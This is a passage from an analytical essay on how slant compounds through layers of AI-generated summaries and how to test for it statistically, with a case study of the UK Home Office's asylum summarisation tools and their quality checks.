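$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_F+x_U),$$

is the push towards reassurance that doesn't depend on the content. Half their difference is the part that does. In the earlier example of a pull towards neutral, the twins would acquire slants of −0.35 and +0.35. The average is zero and half the difference is −0.35, so the pull is visible even though it cancels overall. A test on ordinary reports, most of which lean the same way, would mistake it for a general bias.

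The order of the findings can produce the same pattern. If the favourable twin opens with its good news and the model gives more weight to openings, the favourable twin becomes more favourable and the other less so. Running every pair a second time with the findings in reverse order separates the two effects. An inspector should also check that each twin is believable, because a model might react to an oddity instead of the bad news. For example, a home with 36 incomplete records would be unlikely to get a return visit "within six months".

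Model outputs vary from run to run, so each source should go through the chain several times. Perez and colleagues did this and compared the distribution of scores at each later step with the distribution after the first step. Their test detects any change, including a wider spread, but doesn't show its direction. For slant, averaging the runs for each source and then comparing the same source at different layers is better.

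The most important control is a summary made in one step. The minister's note is slanted partly because it is short, and any writer who reduced a report to one line would have to leave out nearly everything. To find out what the layers add, the same model should also condense each source directly to the length of the final note, for the same reader. Four rewrites at full length complete the comparison:

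| | One step | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full length | Effect of rewriting once | Effect of repetition alone |
| Length of the final note | Effect of compression | Compression and repetition together |

If the note at the top of the chain has a slant of 0.15 and the one-step summary has 0.12, removing layers would achieve little, and the department should allow longer notes. If the one-step summary has only 0.05, the layers are the problem. The actual lengths of the two texts have to match, not just the lengths requested in the prompt. In *Rate-distortion Assessment*, smaller models often wrote less than requested when asked for longer summaries. Shorter rewrites tend to sound more certain, so even a modest difference in length could be mistaken for an effect of layering.

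When reports are merged, the one-step summary has to cover all the reports below the note. Sixty inspection reports of 100 words each fit easily into one prompt for a current model, but the paperwork of a whole ministry may not. If it doesn't, the test can cover one region.

### How many sources the test needs

The usual standard is a test that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none (its significance level). To detect an average slant of $\delta$ when individual scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of sources is approximately

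$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Take a per-layer bias of 0.05, noise of 0.3 at each layer and a carry-over of 0.8. For the first layer alone, the formula gives (2.8 × 0.3 / 0.05)², or about 282 sources. The recurrence given earlier supplies the slant and the spread for later layers:

| Layer | Average slant | Standard deviation | Sources needed |
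|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 282 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.384 | 143 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.429 | 97 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.456 | 75 |
| 6 | 0.184 | 0.483 | 54 |

The slant grows faster than the spread, so a department can detect it at the fourth layer with about a quarter of the sources needed for single summaries. A test of single summaries with 100 sources would probably miss a bias that the same sources would reveal at the top of the chain. If slant didn't carry over between layers, detecting it would take 282 sources at every layer.

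Twins don't change these totals much, since 141 pairs contain 282 reports. Running the model several times on each report can reduce the number of reports needed. If the standard deviation of 0.3 combines 0.20 between sources and 0.22 between runs of the same source, five runs per source lower the first-layer requirement to about 157 sources. That is 785 runs instead of 282, but running a model again usually costs less than having an inspector write another twin.

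Showing that slant compounds requires finding more of it at layer 4 than at layer 1, not just finding it at layer 4. The difference is 0.098. Detecting it takes about 170 sources if both layers are measured in the same chains. Comparing layer 4 with a one-step summary whose slant is 0.05 takes about 245 sources, if the two vary independently. If the one-step summary has a slant of 0.10, the layers add only 0.048, and detecting that takes more than 1,000 sources.

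Differences in claim survival also become easier to detect after more layers. If 0.9 of favourable claims and 0.8 of unfavourable ones survive each layer, the test needs about 200 claims of each kind after one layer and 64 after four. In practice it needs more, because claims from the same report aren't independent: a writer who mentions one fault has less room for the next.

All these figures assume that the noise is 0.3, which is a guess, and they would quadruple if it were twice as large. A pilot with 20 or 30 sources can replace that guess with a measurement and show how much of the noise comes from the judge. The judge's random errors don't feed into the next layer, so if they made up half the variance at layer 1, layer 4 would need only 54 sources. Adding sources would not reduce a constant error in the judge, however.

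The department should also choose its main measure before it sees the results. With five independent measures and no real slant, there is a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each measure at the 1 per cent level lowers that chance but raises the number of sources needed at layer 4 from 75 to about 112.

### Reading the results

The table gives idealized results for a test that compares every text with its source. Real averages would have margins of error, so a department should look at the differences between columns rather than the exact values.

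| Layer 1 | Layer 4 | One-step summary | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Slant compounded, and the layers caused it |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Slant compounded, but a single step to the same length would have added as much |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Slant appeared at the first layer and levelled off |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | Later layers offset the first |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No average slant |

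Slant that compounds may level off later. Four layers are too few to show this clearly, since the average slant at layer 4 would be 0.148 with a carry-over of 0.8 and 0.20 with a carry-over of 1. Running the models for a few more layers than the ministry has would be an easy way to check whether the increases shrink. Perez and colleagues estimated their attractors from the first 10 steps of each chain and found that the predictions agreed well with the texts after 50 steps.

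Comparing the twins can distinguish a pull towards a fixed tone from a constant push sooner. A pull narrows the gap between the twins, while a push leaves it unchanged. If they start at +0.6 and −0.6 and the carry-over is 0.8, the gap after four layers is 0.49 with a pull and 1.2 with a push. That difference is so large compared with the noise that ten pairs should be enough to tell the two apart, though far too few to measure the push itself.

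An average of zero can hide distortion. If half the difference between twins is large, the chain makes good homes look worse and bad homes look better. A spread that grows from layer to layer means that individual notes are drifting in both directions. The claim survival rates show whether a balanced note has kept much of its content.

Failing to find slant does not prove there is none. With 75 sources, the margin of error at layer 4 is about 0.10, so a measured slant of zero is compatible with a true slant of up to 0.10 in either direction. A department would need about 710 sources to show, with 80 per cent power, that the true average lies within 0.05 of zero.

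## How government bodies check AI summaries today

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a language model tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to condense its interviews with asylum seekers into short documents. The official who decides a claim has to study a transcript that can run to 50 pages or more. The transcript is the source, the AI summary is the first layer, and the official's written decision is the second.

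An official evaluation, parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests have revealed some of the checks on this tool. Much of the material comes from the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. According to the group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the summaries come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

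### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office first tried the tool in two of its decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 officials worked with the summaries and 15 without. In September and October, 45 worked with them and 15 without. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers 334 cases that officials logged with the tool and 95 without it.

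Officials with a summary took 23 minutes less on average to review the transcript, a 32 per cent reduction, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool can reduce review time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That may be too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the full record faster without skipping anything. Officials did describe the summary as a refresher. But the pilot didn't measure how much of the transcript they read, so its results don't rule out skimming.

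During the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before an official saw it. They removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or had missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The evaluation's findings about users and decisions therefore cover only the summaries that passed this check. Since the rollout, specialists have checked only a sample, so officials probably now receive some summaries that specialists would have removed during the pilot.

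Even after the screening, six of the 26 people who replied to the survey (23 per cent) weren't fully confident in the information. In this first group, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. The Home Office also surveyed the second group but left out its answers because only six people replied.

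The pilot's summaries didn't say where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left references out to keep the tool simple, and some officials said they saved less time as a result. References would make it easier to check what a summary says, but they would help less with finding omissions, because they only point to the source of what the summary includes.

The pilot also came close to testing whether the summaries changed decisions. Reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups and didn't attribute any of the faulty ones to the tool. Outcomes didn't differ significantly for the most common nationality, and the Home Office acknowledged the numbers were too small to test other groups properly.

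The numbers were small even for the main comparison. If all 429 logged cases had involved one nationality and about half the claims had succeeded, the pilot would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points in the success rate. It could easily have missed a difference of five points, which would affect one claimant in 20.

The officials interviewed afterwards said the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because participants in the face-judging experiments often didn't realize how much an algorithm had influenced them.

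### What can fail a summary

The Open Rights Group says the full rollout took place in April 2026. A ministerial answer of 20 April, copied in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, states that the tool was not yet in operational use, so the rollout must have come late in the month or in stages.

By the end of July, Home Office specialists had examined 203 summaries. Illingworth, citing the department's reply to a freedom of information request, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 without a published result. Summaries that fail, or that a specialist flags, go to a second review, so the 19 may have been flagged without failing. But that would make 64 second reviews, and the reported number is 56. Eight summaries may still have been waiting for a second review, or the 19 may belong to some other category.

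The failure rate depends on what happened to the 19 summaries without a known result. It is 22 per cent if all 203 summaries are counted, or 24 per cent if only the 184 with a known result are. At the second review, 30 of the 56 summaries failed, which is 15 per cent of the original sample. If another eight were waiting and all failed too, the final figure would be 19 per cent.

Only summaries that fail the first review appear to get a second, so the second review can lower the number of failures but can't find any that the first missed. Nearly half of the 56 didn't fail the second time, so borderline cases seem to be common, and a different specialist might have failed some of the 139.

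In September 2026, the Home Office said that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, which covers whether its facts are right. The marking form's five criteria also include relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts in the interview. According to Illingworth, specialists score relevance, but a low score can't make a summary fail.

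A summary could still fail indirectly because of an omission, if a specialist thought the omission made it useless. But a summary can give a good idea of a case and still omit something that changes how the reader judges it. Suppose a claimant says that police arrested her in March, later says May, and then explains that she had mixed up two arrests. A summary that gives both dates without her explanation agrees with the transcript and may well help an official find the relevant passages, but it makes her look unreliable.

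If the tool regularly dropped such explanations, its summaries would be slanted against claimants and could still pass. This kind of loss is plausible, since quotes, claims and hedges were among the first details to disappear in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. If the tool dropped real contradictions instead, its summaries would favour claimants, and the pass rate wouldn't show that either.

The different rules also make it hard to compare the 22 per cent with the pilot's 9 per cent. Specialists in the pilot could remove a summary for missing information alone, while the later rule adds usefulness and excludes relevance. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' view that the later rates are significantly higher. They are higher, but they don't show whether the tool got worse. Specialists found fault with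 about one summary in five after the department had given the tool to all its asylum caseworkers.

### How much the sample can show

The Open Rights Group criticizes the Home Office for checking only 0.3 per cent of the summaries. That figure comes from dividing the 203 checked summaries by an estimated total of about 70,000, which is based on the 17,515 asylum cases the department handles in an average month. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, so the true share could be larger.

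The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, so the share of summaries checked matters little. If specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate of 22 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points, whether the tool wrote 7,000 summaries or 70,000. That is precise enough to establish that the department has a problem, but not to compare groups of claimants. For a nationality that accounted for 20 of the summaries, the margin would be about 18 points, so the tool could fail much more often on its members' interviews without the sample showing it.

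Officials can also report bad summaries by email, and they sent seven reports in four months. Given the failure rate in the sample, they must have received far more than seven bad summaries, unless they hardly used the tool. They may have missed the faults, or corrected for them without reporting them, so the department can learn almost nothing about quality from the low number of reports.

### The official still has the transcript

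The department's main defence is that the tool doesn't decide claims. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the minister then responsible, says officials must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Regular quality checks also cover whether they considered every document submitted in support of the claim. In October 2026, a spokesperson added that the tools only help trained caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department says it monitors the tools regularly and has promised to publish new evaluations.

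This is a safeguard that the minister in the care-home example doesn't have. An asylum official who reads the whole transcript can recover anything the summary left out. But as in Jagiello and Hills's nuclear chains, access to the source may not undo a first impression. If the summary casts doubt on a claimant, an official who reads it first may still doubt the claimant when reading the transcript.

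*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by a campaigner at the Open Rights Group and a co-author from SOAS University of London, says that officials don't have to verify the tool's output against the original material. An official could therefore read both texts, as the rule requires, without checking what the summary left out.

Working conditions may weaken the safeguard further. The borders inspectorate's *An inspection of asylum casework June December 2025* examined training, supervision and quality assurance. The Electronic Immigration Network's account of the findings lists a management focus on productivity, compressed training and limited quality assurance. Asylum decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42.2 per cent a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. New officials, who have the most to gain from a summary, also have the least experience of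 what a good one should contain.

### Who else could notice an omission

Claimants are the people most likely to spot a missing fact, because they know what they said. They can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them that it used AI. Showing them the summary would add a check, but they would have more reason to point out omissions that hurt their case than ones that helped it, so the Home Office would still need its own specialists to find the rest.

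Researchers outside the Home Office can't currently check whether the wording of the tool's prompt adds slant, because the department hasn't published it. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, Britain's information regulator, ruled that the department could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilot because the information concerned the formulation of government policy and someone had provided it in confidence.

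The British government also keeps a public register of algorithms that its departments use. The courts, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have registered summarizing tools, but Illingworth found only one entry from the Home Office, for a tool that deals with visitor visas. The department says development of the asylum tools began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing its records retrospectively. People can learn from such a register that a tool exists, but to trace slant through a hierarchy they would also need to know which documents a model drafted and which earlier documents it used.

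The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit of its AI tools. The borders inspectorate may look at them next year and has asked the Open Rights Group for more information. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate had already found the effectiveness and reliability of one tool to be "varied".

### A tool that summarizes summaries

A second Home Office tool, Asylum Policy Search, comes closer to a chain of summaries. Officials ask it about conditions in a claimant's country, and it finds passages in the department's country notes and uses a model to summarize them. People write those notes by condensing reports from other organisations, so the Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) describes the tool's results as summaries of summaries.

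The department tested this tool from October to December 2024, with 50 officials using it and 30 working without it. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case. They said its answers contained enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, and 79 per cent of those surveyed were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. The tool's design requires officials to open the full note before relying on it.

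All of these checks compare the answer with the note one layer below. Suppose a human rights organisation reports that the police protect some religious converts but not those who preach, and the country note says that protection is generally available. An answer that repeats the note would pass these checks because it matches the text it cites. An official would have to open the original report to find the exception.

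The department had more checks on this tool at first. Experts kept testing it after the rollout, and the system logs every question for possible audits, according to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament. In August 2026 a minister confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The Home Office could still use the logged questions to run the same queries again and compare the answers with the reports behind the country notes.

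### Tests of other tools

Consult, another British government tool, sorts the responses to public consultations into themes. In the government's own test, its choices scored 0.76 against those of human reviewers on a measure called F1. The score combines precision $P$, the share of the tool's labels that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the correct labels that it finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

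A perfect tool would score 1. F1 accounts for omissions because recall falls when the tool misses a theme, whereas the Home Office's pass rule doesn't account for them directly. But F1 doesn't show whether the errors favour one side. Suppose 100 responses support a new rule, 100 oppose it, and the tool assigns 48 labels wrongly. If it correctly identifies 76 responses on each side, its overall F1 is 0.76. If it correctly identifies 90 supporters and 62 opponents, F1 is still 0.76, but the opposition looks much weaker than it is. Reporting recall separately for each side would show the difference.

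In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, compared the model Llama 2 with its own staff at summarizing five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors scored the summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. The human summaries received 81 per cent of the available points, and the model's received 47 per cent. The assessors looked for specific content, such as references to the regulator, so the test could catch omissions. Llama 2 is now very old, and the scores don't show which side of an argument it tended to leave out.

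### Which checks could reveal slant

The pilot's comparison of outcomes is the closest to a test for slant, because it measures the combined effect of the summary and the official who reads it. None of the checks follows the same facts through more than one layer of summaries.

| Check | What it could reveal about slant | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of every summary in the pilot | Serious omissions, without their direction | AI summary |
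| Comparison of outcomes in the pilot | A large effect on decisions | Summary and decision combined |
| Specialists' sample since April 2026 | Omissions, if the department analyses the relevance scores | AI summary |
| Inbox for officials | Only what an official notices and reports | AI summary |
| Regular check of decisions | Whether the official considered the evidence, but not how the summary influenced them | Decision |
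| Consult's F1 score | A difference between sides, if scored separately | Sorting into themes |
| Australian comparison | Omissions, without their direction | AI summary |

The Home Office could learn much more from the sample it already has. Specialists could measure what share of the facts supporting an asylum seeker's case the summaries keep, and do the same for the facts that count against it. The 203 long interviews should contain more than enough of both. Checking the written decisions for the same facts would then show whether officials restore what the summaries omit or leave out even more.
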